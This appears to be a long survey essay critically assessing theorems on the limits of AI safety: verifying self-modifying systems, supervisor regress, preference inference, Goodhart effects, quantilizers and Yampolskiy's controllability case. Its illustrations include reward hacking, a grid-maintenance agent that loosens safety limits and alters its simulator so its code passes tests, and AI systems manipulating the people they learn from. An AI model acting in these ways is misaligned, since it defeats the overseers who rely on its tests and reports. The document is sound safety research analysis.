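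His conclusion is correct for some ways of rewriting a program, but not for all. It holds, for example, if "safe" means that a program outputs 0 when its input is 0, and the new version does so only if the old one halts on input 1. Knowing that the old version is safe then doesn't help predict whether the new one is, because that would require solving the halting problem.

Gumbau Mezquita also objects to the halting machines that Melo and colleagues propose. He grants that an exhaustive search can determine whether any one fixed, finite machine is safe. But a self-modifying system may become a different machine, so he wants a guarantee that covers every finite machine. In 1950 Boris Trakhtenbrot proved that no algorithm can decide which logical statements are true of all finite structures, and Gumbau Mezquita uses this result to rule out such a guarantee.

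However, "all finite structures" has no upper limit on size, and Melo and colleagues want designers to impose one. If neither the system nor its successors can exceed a given amount of memory, there are only finitely many machines to consider. No one has to check them all beforehand, because a checker can examine each new version when the system proposes it. His stronger point is that checking even a single finite machine can be as hard as finding perfect play in generalised chess. Ordinary chess has about 10^44 positions, which is too many to search completely in practice, even though such a search is possible in principle.

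### Permitting only changes with a proof

Suppose people start with a system they have proved safe. Whenever it proposes a new version of itself, it must attach a formal proof that the new version is safe. A simple program checks the proof line by line. If every step is valid, the new version replaces the old one, and otherwise the old version stays. Every version that ever runs is then safe, because the first was proved safe and each replacement needs a valid proof.

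This gate is compatible with Rice's theorem because it gives up completeness, as does any checker that blocks whatever it cannot prove harmless. It can still keep accepting new versions forever, so the system never has to stop changing. Jürgen Schmidhuber's *Gödel Machines* already described, in 2003, a program that rewrites any part of its own code once it has proved the rewrite useful. A cautious gate would also require a proof of safety.

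Gumbau Mezquita discusses this method under its usual name, proof-carrying code. He objects that the system could not take safe actions whose proofs are too complex, and that it would have to stop and wait for each check. Both limitations are real, but neither makes the system narrow in the ordinary sense. He also grants that his theorem does not apply if designers restrict self-modification to a small set of permitted changes. His conclusion about narrow AI holds only because he defines general intelligence as including *unrestricted* self-modification. By that definition, a system able to do every human job would be narrow if it needed permission to change its own code. A program with fixed code can also keep learning, since it can store what it learns as data.

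The conclusion therefore does not apply to a cautious verifier. How useful such a verifier would be depends on how many worthwhile changes can be proved safe. Scrivens (2026) tries to measure this in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems*. At step n, a gate accepts an unsafe change with probability δ_n and a safe one with probability TPR_n. Ideally, the sum of the δ_n would stay finite, to limit the total risk, while the sum of the TPR_n would grow without limit, so that improvement never ended.

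A gate that classifies changes by their features usually cannot keep the expected number of wrong acceptances finite while accepting an unlimited number of safe changes. If safe and unsafe changes overlap in those features, then TPR_n ≤ C × δ_n^β, where TPR_n is the share of safe changes accepted at step n, δ_n is the share of unsafe changes accepted, C is a constant and β is less than 1. Lowering the error rate δ_n therefore lowers the limit on how many safe changes the gate can accept. When the error rate falls as a power of n, such as 1/n², both totals are finite. Scrivens notes that some slower schedules avoid this result, but they help the classifier little over any realistic period. In one worked case, with a million proposals and an expected total of one wrong acceptance, the best possible classifier accepts about 87 safe changes, while a verifier that can prove half of the safe changes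 safe accepts 500,000. *Empirical Validation of the Classification-Verification Dichotomy for AI Safety Gates* (2026) found that none of the 18 classifier set-ups tested met both conditions.

Scrivens describes a simple verifier. It starts with a controller that has a known safety margin m, such as one that keeps a robot's path at least m = 2 metres from any obstacle. If the path can shift by at most L = 4 metres for each unit of change in the controller's parameters, any change smaller than m/L = 0.5 units is safe, and the gate accepts it.

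But all the accepted versions stay close to the original, so even an endless series of accepted changes may not improve the system much. To go further, someone has to verify a new starting point. The guarantee also covers only the situations on a predefined list. When Scrivens applied the method to GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, "safe" meant only that the model did not become more than twice as bad at predicting text. All 50 sampled changes within the limit passed, which is promising, but the test did not prove that such changes are safe because the value of L was an estimate.

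*Falsifiable Release Gates for Self-Improving Systems* (2026) reports a working system with a similarly modest guarantee. At every release, an automated check covered all cases in a bounded model to confirm that no action could bypass the safety gate. This property is useful and much easier to define than harmlessness.

Certification is harder still if the system may also replace its proof checker. Löb's theorem implies that a consistent formal system that includes arithmetic cannot prove that everything it proves is true. The current version of the system may therefore be unable to prove that a successor using the same logic will reach only true conclusions. LessWrong's *tiling agents* describes this as a failure of trust between an agent and the copies it creates. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) explains that approving one action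 is easier than approving every judgement a successor might make.

One way around the problem is to forbid the system from rewriting certain parts of its code. If the checker is among those parts, people only need to establish once that it works, and the rest of the system can still change. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) instead accepts approximate trust in a successor over a limited period, which avoids the theorem but no longer provides a certificate.

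### The regress of supervisors

Developers might use a second AI system, instead of a fixed checker, to supervise the first, and a third to supervise the second. Research on this approach, called scalable oversight, includes schemes in which AI systems debate each other before a judge.

Gumbau Mezquita argues that adding supervisors never makes it possible to certify an AI system as safe. A supervisor weaker than the system it oversees can inspect only part of that system's behaviour, and the system could misbehave in the rest. A supervisor strong enough to represent all of the behaviour would itself be a general AI, and it might modify itself until it no longer supervised correctly. It would then need its own supervisor, so however many are added, the last one remains uncertified.

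His proof about weak supervisors assumes that they judge only by outputs on a limited set of inputs, so it is another result about black-box testing. A proof checker is much weaker than the systems it checks, but it can certify them because checking a proof is far easier than finding one. His proof about strong supervisors assumes that they modify themselves, which designers do not have to allow. A tower of supervisors can therefore end in a small, fixed program that people have verified.

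The argument is stronger against oversight that does not use formal proofs. A debate between AI systems may persuade the judge of something false, and an AI monitor may miss what it was not trained to notice. More supervisors can make an undetected failure less likely, especially if they fail in different ways. But the probability of such a failure still depends on how far people can trust the supervisors, and adding more of them cannot certify that the system is safe.

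### *The Alignment Trap* and small tolerances

In *The Alignment Trap*, Jasper Yao makes the more sweeping claim that perfect safety through machine learning is logically impossible. Developers use machine learning because nobody can list all the rules for behaving well. Yao argues that teaching a system those rules would require examples of every case, which would be just as impossible to list. But machine learning is useful because it can generalise from incomplete examples. The serious worry that it may generalise badly where safety is concerned does not make perfect safety logically impossible.

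Yao also claims that safe policies have measure zero even if people tolerate a small rate of error. (A policy is a complete description of how a system responds to its inputs.) The decisive step of the proof wrongly treats the policies that meet a loose standard as a subset of those that meet a strict one. The reverse is true, since every policy with at most one error in a million also has at most one in a thousand, while many policies meet only the looser standard.

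Yao's own assumptions lead to the opposite conclusion. The proof assumes that the error rate changes continuously with the system's parameters. If even one perfectly safe policy exists, then all policies with sufficiently similar parameters have error rates below the tolerance, and together they fill a region with positive volume. Yao's experiment found such policies by random sampling, without any training. Of the 50,000 policies sampled, 186 (0.372%) had a hazard probability below 0.01.

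The claim that nobody can feasibly verify safety has a similar weakness. Yao proves that verification remains as hard as some of the hardest problems in its class when some errors are tolerated, but only if the tolerated error rate is below 2^−m for inputs of m bits. Since there are 2^m possible inputs, a single faulty one exceeds that rate, so the proof still covers only systems that are allowed no errors. Yao expects society to require an error rate of at most one in a billion from powerful AI and calls verifying this intractable. But one in a billion is below 2^−m only if m is 29 or less, and a computer can easily try all 537 million inputs of 29 bits. For longer inputs, the proof does not apply to this error rate.

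Yao is more convincing on why rare failures matter. A capable system with the wrong goal might search for situations in which its safeguards fail, so an error rate from random testing could greatly understate the risk.

The paper ends with three options. Developers could limit AI systems to a level of capability that people can verify, look for new methods that make systems safe by construction, or "accept blind risk", which means building highly capable systems without proof of safety and relying on tests and monitoring. Developers who took the third option would still be trying to reduce the risk, rather than resigning themselves to it. Yao does not recommend this option, and describes current AI development as a form of engineering malpractice. Developers could also combine the options, for example by limiting what a system can do while still testing it, monitoring it and looking for better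 methods.

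## Imperfect objectives and the limits of specifying human values

A safety certificate is only as good as its definition of "safe", and a program that screens an AI system's outputs needs a definition too. If nobody can write down what people want, even a perfect checker will check for the wrong thing. One possible solution is to leave the definition to the AI system, which could learn what people want by watching what they do.

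### One act, two opposite goals

In reinforcement learning, a designer supplies a reward function, which assigns a number to each action in each situation, and the system learns behaviour that earns a high total. Inverse reinforcement learning tries to infer the reward function from a person's behaviour. This is difficult because people make mistakes, so their behaviour doesn't always serve their goals. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proves that an observer cannot work out a person's goals from behaviour alone without knowing how rational the person is.

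They describe a person as a reward function R, which is what the person wants, and a planner p, which turns those wants into actions and includes every bias and error. The person's behaviour is p(R). An observer sees only the behaviour and has to recover both p and R from it. This is like having to name two numbers when told only that their product is 12. They could be 3 and 4, but they could also be −3 and −4.

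Suppose Maria takes an umbrella whenever rain is forecast. At least three pairs fit what she does:

| Explanation | Reward for taking the umbrella | Reward for leaving it | How she chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| She wants to stay dry and is competent | +1 | −1 | Picks the highest reward |
| She wants to get wet and is incompetent | −1 | +1 | Picks the lowest reward |
| She wants nothing | 0 | 0 | Follows a fixed habit |

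Watching Maria for longer doesn't help, because the explanations predict the same behaviour in every situation she could face. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer can already predict her perfectly. Asking her doesn't help either, because her answers are also behaviour. Someone who wanted to get wet and always chose the worst means to her ends would tell people that she wanted to stay dry. For any behaviour and any reward function, there is a planner that would produce that behaviour from that reward function.

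When several explanations fit equally well, the usual rule is to prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the explanation. The program for incompetent Maria is the program for competent Maria with two minus signs added, so the two are almost equally long. The explanation that Maria follows a fixed habit is among the shortest, because it only has to record what she does.

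The explanation people would find reasonable is probably longer, because it has to separate what a person wants from the mistakes they make. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. A full account of a person would have to include the size of this effect and why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann prove their results about the other explanations, but they support this part of the argument with examples and call it a conjecture.

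Even if two explanations are "almost equally long", the small difference in length could matter. A common way of favouring simplicity halves an explanation's probability for each extra bit in its program, so a ten-bit difference would mean odds of about 1,000 to 1 in favour of the shorter one. But the choice of programming language can determine which of the two Marias has the shorter program, and if the conjecture is right, the fixed habit has a shorter program than either.

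Yet people infer what others want all the time, and their conclusions often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share "normative assumptions", which do not come from observation. An example would be that people usually act in ways that help them get what they want. Designers would have to build such assumptions into an AI system. Armstrong and Mindermann call their result "no reason for despair".

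Economists and computer scientists already work this way. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives an example from sport, in which an analyst who assumes that a server wants to win the game can infer the server's beliefs from the server's choices. *More Than Irrational* (2025) assumes that people's errors come from imperfect memory, and infers the limits of a simulated person's memory from their behaviour. Its memory model is probably too simple for real people. Most methods also assume that a person's way of choosing stays the same, though *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) tries to infer the goals of someone who is still learning how to achieve them.

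The theorem therefore rules out learning people's values from their behaviour without any assumptions about people, but designers don't have to work without assumptions. The remaining danger is that the assumptions are wrong. An AI system built on wrong assumptions about how people make mistakes might become very confident about the wrong goal, and more data would not correct it.

### Three people and no common ranking

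Even if an AI system knew exactly what each person wanted, it would have to combine their wishes. Suppose three residents are choosing what their town should build, and each ranks the options:

- Ana prefers the park to the library and the library to the pool.
- Ben prefers the library to the pool and the pool to the park.
- Chloe prefers the pool to the park and the park to the library.

Ana and Chloe prefer the park to the library, Ana and Ben prefer the library to the pool, and Ben and Chloe prefer the pool to the park. Each option loses to another by two votes to one, a pattern called a Condorcet cycle.

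Cycles are a problem for the standard method of training language models on human feedback. People compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to score each answer, and developers train the language model to produce answers with high scores. But no set of scores can match the three votes, because the park would need a higher score than the library, the library a higher score than the pool, and the pool a higher score than the park. Liu, Long and colleagues (2025) proved in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* that when there are no ties, a reward model can match the majority's preferences if and only if those preferences contain no cycle.

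With three possible answers, about 6% of the ways to divide a population among the six possible rankings produce a cycle. If people's rankings are drawn at random from certain distributions, the probability of at least one cycle approaches 1 as the number of answers grows. Real opinions are less random. Liu and colleagues also show that a cycle need not affect the final choice, because a fourth answer may beat all three in the cycle.

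When no option beats all the others, they recommend using the comparisons directly, without scores, to find a way of answering that no rival would beat in a majority vote. For the three residents, this means choosing each project a third of the time. In *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, Eckersley reaches a similar conclusion from impossibility theorems in ethics, and argues that advanced AI should not have a single utility function (a score for every outcome).

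Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2025) go further in *Position*, arguing that no method of training on human feedback can at once represent the values of a global population, resist manipulation and unexpected conditions, and remain computationally feasible, because the computation required doubles with each added dimension of context. However, they call a system representative if its estimated score is close to the population's average score for it. A random survey of about 10,000 people can measure an average to within one percentage point, however large the population is. The exponential growth in computation therefore comes from demanding good behaviour in every context and has little to do with how diverse people are. An average can also hide a minority who find the system intolerable. Sahoo and colleagues suggest narrower targets, such as a core of about 30 human-rights values and tests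 on about 100 realistic scenarios.

This kind of disagreement means an AI can't be aligned with everyone if that means giving everyone their first choice. It matters much less for preventing catastrophe. Ana, Ben and Chloe would all rank flooding the town below any of the three projects, and a cycle among those projects doesn't change that.

### When a measure becomes a target

In practice, developers train AI systems on a proxy objective, an imperfect stand-in for what people want. Goodhart's law holds that when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure. In a well-known case, an AI system trained to play the boat-racing game CoastRunners earned a high score by driving in circles and never finished the race.

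Goodhart's law is a tendency, and mathematicians have begun to work out when it applies. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) write the measure as the true goal plus an error. They found that the outcome depends on how often the error takes extreme values. Statisticians say a distribution has a light tail when extreme values are rare, as with human height, and a heavy tail when they are more common, as with wealth, where a few people have thousands of times more than the average.

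Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, worked through two examples in which a score is the sum of the true goal and an error. In the first, the goal and the error both follow a bell curve, which has a light tail. If they are independent and the goal has three times the variance of the error, about three quarters of a very high score reflects real success. The score overstates that success, but pursuing a higher score still advances the goal without limit. In the second, the error has a heavy tail and the largest errors tend to occur where the goal is low. Demanding a higher score then selects for error, and the expected value of the goal falls towards its minimum. For one setting of the parameters, doubling the required score cuts the expected value of the goal to a quarter.

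Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, argue that the harmful case is a plausible default for general-purpose AI. They say that human wishes are too vague to write down as a formula, and that training would not fully achieve the formula anyway, because networks, data and computing time are finite. Since nobody can measure the gap between the formula and the real goal, nobody can tell in advance when further optimisation will start to do harm. They conclude that developers need a principled limit on optimisation, such as ending training early or restricting the size of the model.

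Not knowing the size of the gap is a good reason for caution, but it does not show that the gap is harmful. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity* (2026) stresses that stronger optimisation does not always reduce performance on the real goal, and that designers should test a proxy under the pressure they intend to put on it. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that a high score usually reflects real quality early in training. Later, scores and quality diverge and the model learns to look good to its evaluators, though total collapse is rare.

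### How much information a safe objective needs

Most known failures caused by imperfect objectives have done little damage, and designers can usually fix a bad objective once they notice the problem. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) argue that this will change as AI systems become more capable, and prove that catastrophe follows under certain conditions.

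Their model has a designer, an AI agent and an environment. The true reward r\* gives every outcome a value between −1 and 1 according to what the designer wants. The agent sees only a proxy reward r̂, which might come from hand-written code or from a network trained on human choices. It then learns everything about its environment and picks the course of action with the highest expected proxy reward. Both rewards are consequentialist, meaning they depend only on the outcome, not on the actions that led to it. Such objectives are attractive because a designer can reward an agent for curing cancer without knowing how to cure it.

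Marklund and colleagues call an agent's performance catastrophic if it falls below a safety threshold, V†, which they set between two values based on different kinds of ignorance. The first, the contemporary value V₀, is the best that an agent can achieve if it knows nothing about the world or the designer's wishes. They call it contemporary because such an agent leaves things much as they are. A humanoid robot with an untrained network, for example, would fall over and lie there. The second, the primordial value V̄, is the best expected result from an agent that knows the world perfectly and pursues an arbitrary goal with great skill. They take V̄ to be far lower than V₀ because a world rearranged for an arbitrary purpose would probably have little in it that people value.

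Their main example is an agent that maintains an electricity grid's software and is rewarded for reducing outages and passing simulation tests. Most outages occur because safety equipment shuts down part of the grid, so the agent loosens the safety limits. It then alters the simulator so that its code still passes. An incompetent agent could not have done this, since nobody would have accepted its code.

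The central theorem gives a minimum for the information that a safe proxy must contain about the true reward, measured in bits:

I(r\*; r̂) ≥ (1/p) × D(V† ‖ V̄ + σ̄/2)

Here σ̄ is the standard deviation of the results of pursuing an arbitrary goal. D treats its two arguments as probabilities and measures how far apart they are. The highest probability with which a capable agent could bring about any single outcome it aims for is p. If p is small, most safe outcomes will turn out to be unachievable, and the designer has to list many alternatives.

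For example, if V† is 0.5 and V̄ + σ̄/2 is 0.001, D is about 4 bits. If p is one in a billion, the proxy then needs at least 4 billion bits. A person who chooses between two outcomes provides at most one bit, so this would take at least 4 billion human judgements. However, 4 billion bits is only half a gigabyte of data.

Marklund and colleagues suggest much larger quantities. Specifying a single safe outcome might take terabytes, and the designer might need millions or billions of them. In their formula, D can reach one terabyte with V† at 0.5 only if V̄ + σ̄/2 is about 2 to the power of minus 16 trillion. Almost every outcome of pursuing an arbitrary goal would have to be extraordinarily close to worthless. This may be true of a world described in complete detail, but it is an assumption that the theorem does not establish.

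The theorem also assumes that the value of one outcome provides no information about the value of any other. An agent that knew a blackout on Monday was bad would have no reason to think a blackout on Tuesday was bad. Marklund and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and prove a second version, in which the agent knows how outcomes are grouped and all outcomes in a group have the same value. The multiplier 1/p then depends on how easily an agent can reach a group.

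They argue that the multiplier would stay just as large, but only by assuming that the outcomes in a group are all within reach or all out of reach. This is reasonable when the outcomes are nearly identical. But if "the power stays on and nobody gets hurt" were a single group, a capable agent could reach it in almost any environment, so p would be close to 1 and the multiplier would almost disappear. The dispute is then whether designers can define such a broad group without leaving a loophole.

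Another condition is that the agent can learn nothing about what is achievable from what people value. This too is doubtful, because people's wishes developed in the world as it is. The state in which people keep their homes, hospitals and power stations is evidence of both what they want and what is possible.

### Limiting capability by the right amount

The same paper contains a result that counts against the claim that restriction cannot help. Marklund and colleagues add a limit on how hard the agent may optimise. The limited agent starts from P₀, an even mixture of the best courses of action available to someone who knows nothing. It then chooses a new mixture P that maximises

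λ × (expected proxy reward) − D(P ‖ P₀).

The last term penalises the agent for moving away from the starting mixture, and λ sets the optimisation pressure. With λ at zero, the agent stays at P₀. As λ grows, the penalty matters less and the agent comes closer to pure maximisation.

They prove that however few bits the designer can communicate, there is some proxy and some positive λ with which the agent does better than the contemporary value. The only condition for this result, which they call Goldilocks' Law, is that some of the starting courses of action might really be better than others. Even a crude proxy can help an agent choose among ordinary options, but heavy optimisation moves the agent towards rare options where the proxy's errors are largest.

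Developers already use two limits of this kind. They penalise a language model for moving too far from its original behaviour, and they stop training before the model has fully optimised its reward. In the theoretical model, such restrictions turn a catastrophic agent into a useful one. Someone who accepts every premise of the catastrophe theorem therefore has a reason to restrict a system's capability rather than give up on restricting it.

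Goldilocks' Law gives no method for finding the right λ, and the improvement it guarantees could be tiny. Marklund and colleagues also note that limiting capability limits the benefits. The law applies to well-chosen proxies, but some proxies do harm under any amount of pressure, as a small example about trains shows.

### The railway example

*Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that controls two switches at a railway junction. Two trains are approaching, and each can go straight or turn. People would like both trains to go straight, because turning slows them down. If both turn, they crash. The agent's values match human values for every setting of the switches except the one that causes the crash.

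| Setting | Human value | Agent's value |
|---|---|---|
| Both trains go straight | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Only train 2 turns | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Only train 1 turns | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Both turn and crash | 0.0 | 1.0 |

The outcome depends on how strongly the agent optimises. Cross and colleagues describe a "Boltzmann optimiser", which starts with a probability p(x) for each setting x, multiplies it by e^(k × g(x)), and rescales the results to add up to 1. Here g(x) is the agent's value for x, and k is the agent's optimising power. The figures below apply this formula to the railway values. In the middle columns, all four settings start equally likely. The last column starts with a 1% chance of a crash and a 33% chance of each other setting.

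| Optimising power k | Chance of a crash, even start | Expected human value, even start | Expected human value, 1% start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25% | 0.50 | 0.66 |
| 1 | 31% | 0.49 | 0.70 |
| 10 | 70% | 0.26 | 0.81 |
| 50 | 99% | 0.006 | 0.16 |

If all outcomes start out equally likely, more optimising power always makes things worse for people, so it is best not to let this agent optimise at all. If crashes are rare to begin with, moderate optimisation is useful because at first it mainly shifts probability from the slower settings to the best one. But at a power of 50, the high value the agent places on the crash outweighs the crash's low starting probability. The right limit on optimisation therefore depends on both the proxy and what the system would do without optimisation.

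A simple restriction can prevent the crash in this example. Railways have long used interlocking, which physically prevents signallers from choosing conflicting settings. If it rules out the double turn, the agent's values match human values for all the remaining settings, and greater optimising power brings the result closer to 0.9. This works because engineers can identify the crash beforehand, but an AI system acting in the wider world has far more ways to cause harm, and nobody can list them all.

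Cross and colleagues use the railway to illustrate a general theorem. Suppose training guarantees that the agent's values differ from human values in at most a fraction β of all possible states, and that people regard no state as perfect. If β allows a difference in even one state, some agent that meets this guarantee is catastrophic, because it could value most the state that people consider worst. With 20 switches, the railway has 1,048,576 settings, so β would have to be less than one in a million to rule out such an agent.

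When states vary continuously, a test with any tolerance above zero will pass some catastrophic agent. The agent's values could be human values plus a spike in value at the worst state, too narrow for the test to exclude. Even an agent that cares about everything people care about can balance those things badly. Cross and colleagues imagine a restaurant agent that values both the number of meals and customers' satisfaction but sacrifices satisfaction completely to serve more meals.

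These theorems all show that a catastrophic proxy exists, but Cross and colleagues note that this does not make one likely. They describe the spiked function as unnatural and expect that most natural proxies meeting a strict test would suit people well. Calculating the risk would require knowing how likely training is to produce each set of values. Some evidence suggests that training favours simple functions. But, as with Maria's umbrella, what counts as simple depends on the language used to describe it, and nobody has yet identified the right language for a real training process.

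The theorems support Yao's warning in *The Alignment Trap* that rare failures matter. An agent that agrees with human values in 99.99% of states is not necessarily safe to run at unlimited power.

### Quantilizers

Designers could build systems that do not maximise their objective, instead of trying to perfect the objective itself. Jessica Taylor proposed one such design, the quantilizer, which the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *New paper* (2015) describes. A quantilizer needs a base distribution, such as the actions a person might take and the probability of each. It ranks the actions by expected score and picks at random from the top 10%, or some other fraction q. It therefore does better than a typical person by the measure it is given, but it rarely does anything that a person would be very unlikely to do.

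Choosing from the top 10% makes any particular action at most ten times as likely as in the base distribution, which guarantees that the expected harm is at most ten times as high too. The limit applies even to harms that nobody thought to include in the objective. If a person would take a disastrous action once in a million decisions, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 will take it at most ten times in a million. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares this to picking an apple from a large heap that contains one rotten apple. A random pick is very likely to be fine, but a search for the most extreme apple might end with the rotten one.

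The guarantee is only as good as the base distribution. In the railway example with a 1% chance of a crash, the agent ranks the crash first, so crashes make up a tenth of the top 10%, and a quantilizer with q = 0.1 would crash the trains one time in ten. The expected human value would be 0.81, about the same as for the Boltzmann optimiser at a power of 10, but no railway would tolerate that risk. *Embedded Agency* asks where a trustworthy distribution would come from. MIRI notes that ordinary quantilizers also do badly when they face the same situation repeatedly.

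Quantilization also makes a system less useful. If a cure for a disease requires a plan that people would think of once in a trillion attempts, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 will almost never choose it. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) predicts that limiting the amount of optimisation would reduce performance too much to be worthwhile. It considers limiting how far ahead a system plans more promising. In experiments it cites, language-model agents trained only on short-term results and a supervisor's approval did not learn multi-step tricks for inflating their reward.

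Other researchers want to drop the objective function altogether. *Aspiration based non maximizing ai agent designs* expresses doubt that any function could make an advanced system behave morally when maximised, and describes work to develop agents that use no utility function. Marklund and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem does not cover many existing systems, which also do not explicitly maximise anything once deployed, because developers usually train a model for a limited time and then fix its parameters. Some researchers worry that such a model may still behave as if it were maximising something. Marklund and colleagues leave open whether these fixed models are safe.

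### Objectives that people can correct

The catastrophe theorem assumes that the designer specifies the proxy once, before the agent learns about its environment. Marklund and colleagues call this "clearly not optimal" and describe three ways to improve the proxy during use. The designer can respond to what the agent does, the agent can ask about outcomes it is unsure of, and the agent can pick up clues about people's wishes from its surroundings. The designer then only has to judge the situations that arise instead of planning for every possible environment. In the grid example, an agent that asked before loosening the safety limits would need one answer instead of terabytes of instructions.

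Nobody has yet shown under what conditions this prevents catastrophe. The agent has to recognise which changes are worth asking about, and people have to understand its questions. Großmann points out that finite feedback cannot guarantee that a system has learned the intended objective. Some mistakes also cannot be corrected.

Continued learning creates another risk, because the agent can influence the people it learns from. An agent rewarded for satisfying people's wishes might find it easier to change those wishes than to satisfy them. Armstrong and Mindermann suggest defining such manipulation as leading people into situations where they choose badly by their own standards. To detect this, an observer must distinguish people's mistakes from their goals, which again requires assumptions about how people choose.

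## Roman Yampolskiy's case that advanced AI cannot be controlled

An objective that people can correct protects them only while they can correct it. In *On the Controllability of Artificial Intelligence*, Yampolskiy (2022) argues that people cannot permanently keep the ability to correct an AI more intelligent than they are. He concludes that humanity could not stay safely in control of such an AI and still benefit from it.

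Yampolskiy studies only the hardest case, a superintelligence that keeps improving itself, because a method that worked there would also work in easier cases. That is true, but even if no method works in the hardest case, one may still work in an easier case. He leaves most of the easier cases for later research, though he grants that people can fully control a simple program that plays tic-tac-toe.

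### Four ways to obey a passenger

Suppose a passenger in a self-driving car says, "Please stop the car!" Yampolskiy distinguishes four kinds of control by what the car does.

| Kind of control | What the car does | What the passenger gains | What the passenger loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit | Stops at once, even in the middle of a highway | Literal obedience | Protection from a careless order |
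| Implicit | Stops at the first safe place, such as the shoulder | Some common sense about danger | An immediate stop |
| Aligned | Guesses that the passenger needs a restroom and drives to the next rest stop | Help with what the passenger probably meant | The stop actually requested, if the guess is wrong |
| Delegated | Stops at a gym without any order, because it believes a workout would do the passenger good | Care from a system that may know better | Any say in the decision |

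In each successive row, the car has more autonomy and the passenger has less authority. Yampolskiy argues that neither end of the range is safe. An AI under explicit control is only as safe as the person giving the orders, who may be foolish or malicious. Under delegated control, people depend entirely on the AI's judgement. He compares people in this position to babies, who are much better off with capable parents but are not in charge.

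Some researchers have suggested a fifth kind, in which a person and an AI merge into a cyborg. Yampolskiy expects the human brain to become the slow part of the combination and eventually to drop out of it.

Yampolskiy sketches the general pattern as two curves, with autonomy rising and human control falling as a system becomes more capable. He also equates more autonomy with less safety, but his own example contradicts this, because the car that pulls over to the shoulder is both more autonomous and safer than the one that stops in a traffic lane. Some autonomy can therefore improve safety, at least while the system's judgement is good. Yampolskiy allows for a compromise in which people give up some capability in return for some control, and writes that such a system could be "very beneficial and present only a limited degree of risk".

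### An order that no system can obey

To prove that explicit control must fail, Yampolskiy imagines giving an AI the order "Disobey!" If the AI obeys, it has to disobey, and if it disobeys, it also fails to follow orders. He models this on the liar paradox ("This sentence is false") and on Kurt Gödel's proof that some true mathematical statements cannot be proved within a given system.

The paradox shows that nothing can obey every possible order, but it has little to do with intelligence. In *Impossibility Results in AI*, Brcic and Yampolskiy (2021) acknowledge that the argument applies equally to humans, and even to a person's attempts at self-control. They call the conditions of the proof "degenerate" and say that it covers only explicit control, and that the other three kinds need more research. A system that cannot obey "Disobey!" may still obey other orders. For example, a car that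 ignores the word may stop every time a passenger asks it to.

Another of Yampolskiy's arguments against delegated control concerns a proposal by Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, that a superintelligence should do what humanity would want if people knew more and thought faster. Yampolskiy argues that the wishes of this improved humanity would be so foreign to present-day people that the AI would have to remake or replace those people. The improved humanity might even decide that nobody should have children.

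This assumes that the AI would impose distant conclusions all at once. Yampolskiy also argues that people are unsafe as long as a superintelligence's values differ from theirs, and that an adviser with the same values would not be very useful. But a doctor can share a patient's wish to get well and still be useful, because the doctor knows more about how to achieve that.

Yampolskiy says only that implicit and aligned control trade safety against control and guarantee neither. After von Wendt and Ellen summarised the paper in *Limits to the Controllability of AGI*, one reader objected that it addressed two extremes and gave no support for ruling out everything between them. The objection is fair, since most proposals for controlling AI fall between those extremes.

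### Full control and adequate control

Yampolskiy argues that a partial guarantee is worthless when the possible harm is human extinction. *Why They Disagree* (2025) sets out his reasoning as a series of premises. Permanent safety would require the most complex software ever written to have no bugs for a hundred years or more. Nobody has achieved this with any complex software, and after an extinction there is no second attempt. He calls the goal a "perpetual safety machine", by analogy with a perpetual motion machine.

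The analogy is weak because the laws of physics rule out perpetual motion, but no known law rules out a long period without a catastrophe. The premises also treat every bug as if it could be fatal. Imperfect control does not make disaster certain, because the total risk depends on how likely a fatal failure is and whether that likelihood falls over time. A 1% risk each year adds up to 63% over a century, while a 0.01% yearly risk adds up to about 1%. If the risk started at 1% and halved every year, the total would stay below 2% forever. Nobody can measure these risks for a superintelligence, and they might rise as it improved.

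Some of the theorems that Yampolskiy borrows from control theory have the same limitation. He quotes the cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby on regulators that respond to errors. A thermostat, for example, can never hold a room at exactly the right temperature, because it needs a deviation before it can react, but it still keeps the room comfortable. Yampolskiy also cites the good regulator theorem, which is roughly that the best and simplest regulator of a system must contain a model of it. He argues that people cannot model a superintelligence and so cannot control one. Brcic and Yampolskiy point out that the theorem concerns optimal control, and that a sufficiently good regulator need not be optimal.

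The thermostat's task is easier than controlling a superintelligence, which could look for ways to defeat its controls. Yampolskiy's more persuasive argument is that every safety method has weaknesses a superintelligence could find. This is a reason to expect adequate control to be difficult, though his proof does not establish that it will be.

How much control is adequate also depends on what people want to control. Chin and colleagues argue that control exists at different levels, and that people can lose it at a lower level while keeping it at a higher one. The passenger whose car won't stop on the highway has lost control of the brakes but may still arrive safely at the right destination. They add that control is relative to who holds it. If the car obeyed every passenger, its manufacturer would have little control over how people used it.

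### Adding up limits from other fields

Yampolskiy supports his proof with results from more than a dozen fields, including economics, physics and cybersecurity. Three of the limits concern what people can know about an AI system:

- *Explanation*: people cannot get an explanation of some decisions that is both completely accurate and understandable. A full record of the computation would be too long to follow, and a shorter account leaves something out.
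- *Prediction*: people cannot precisely and consistently predict what a more intelligent system will do.
- *Verification*: people cannot be completely certain that a system is safe. A proof may contain mistakes, and even a correct proof about a program does not cover everything that can happen to a physical machine.

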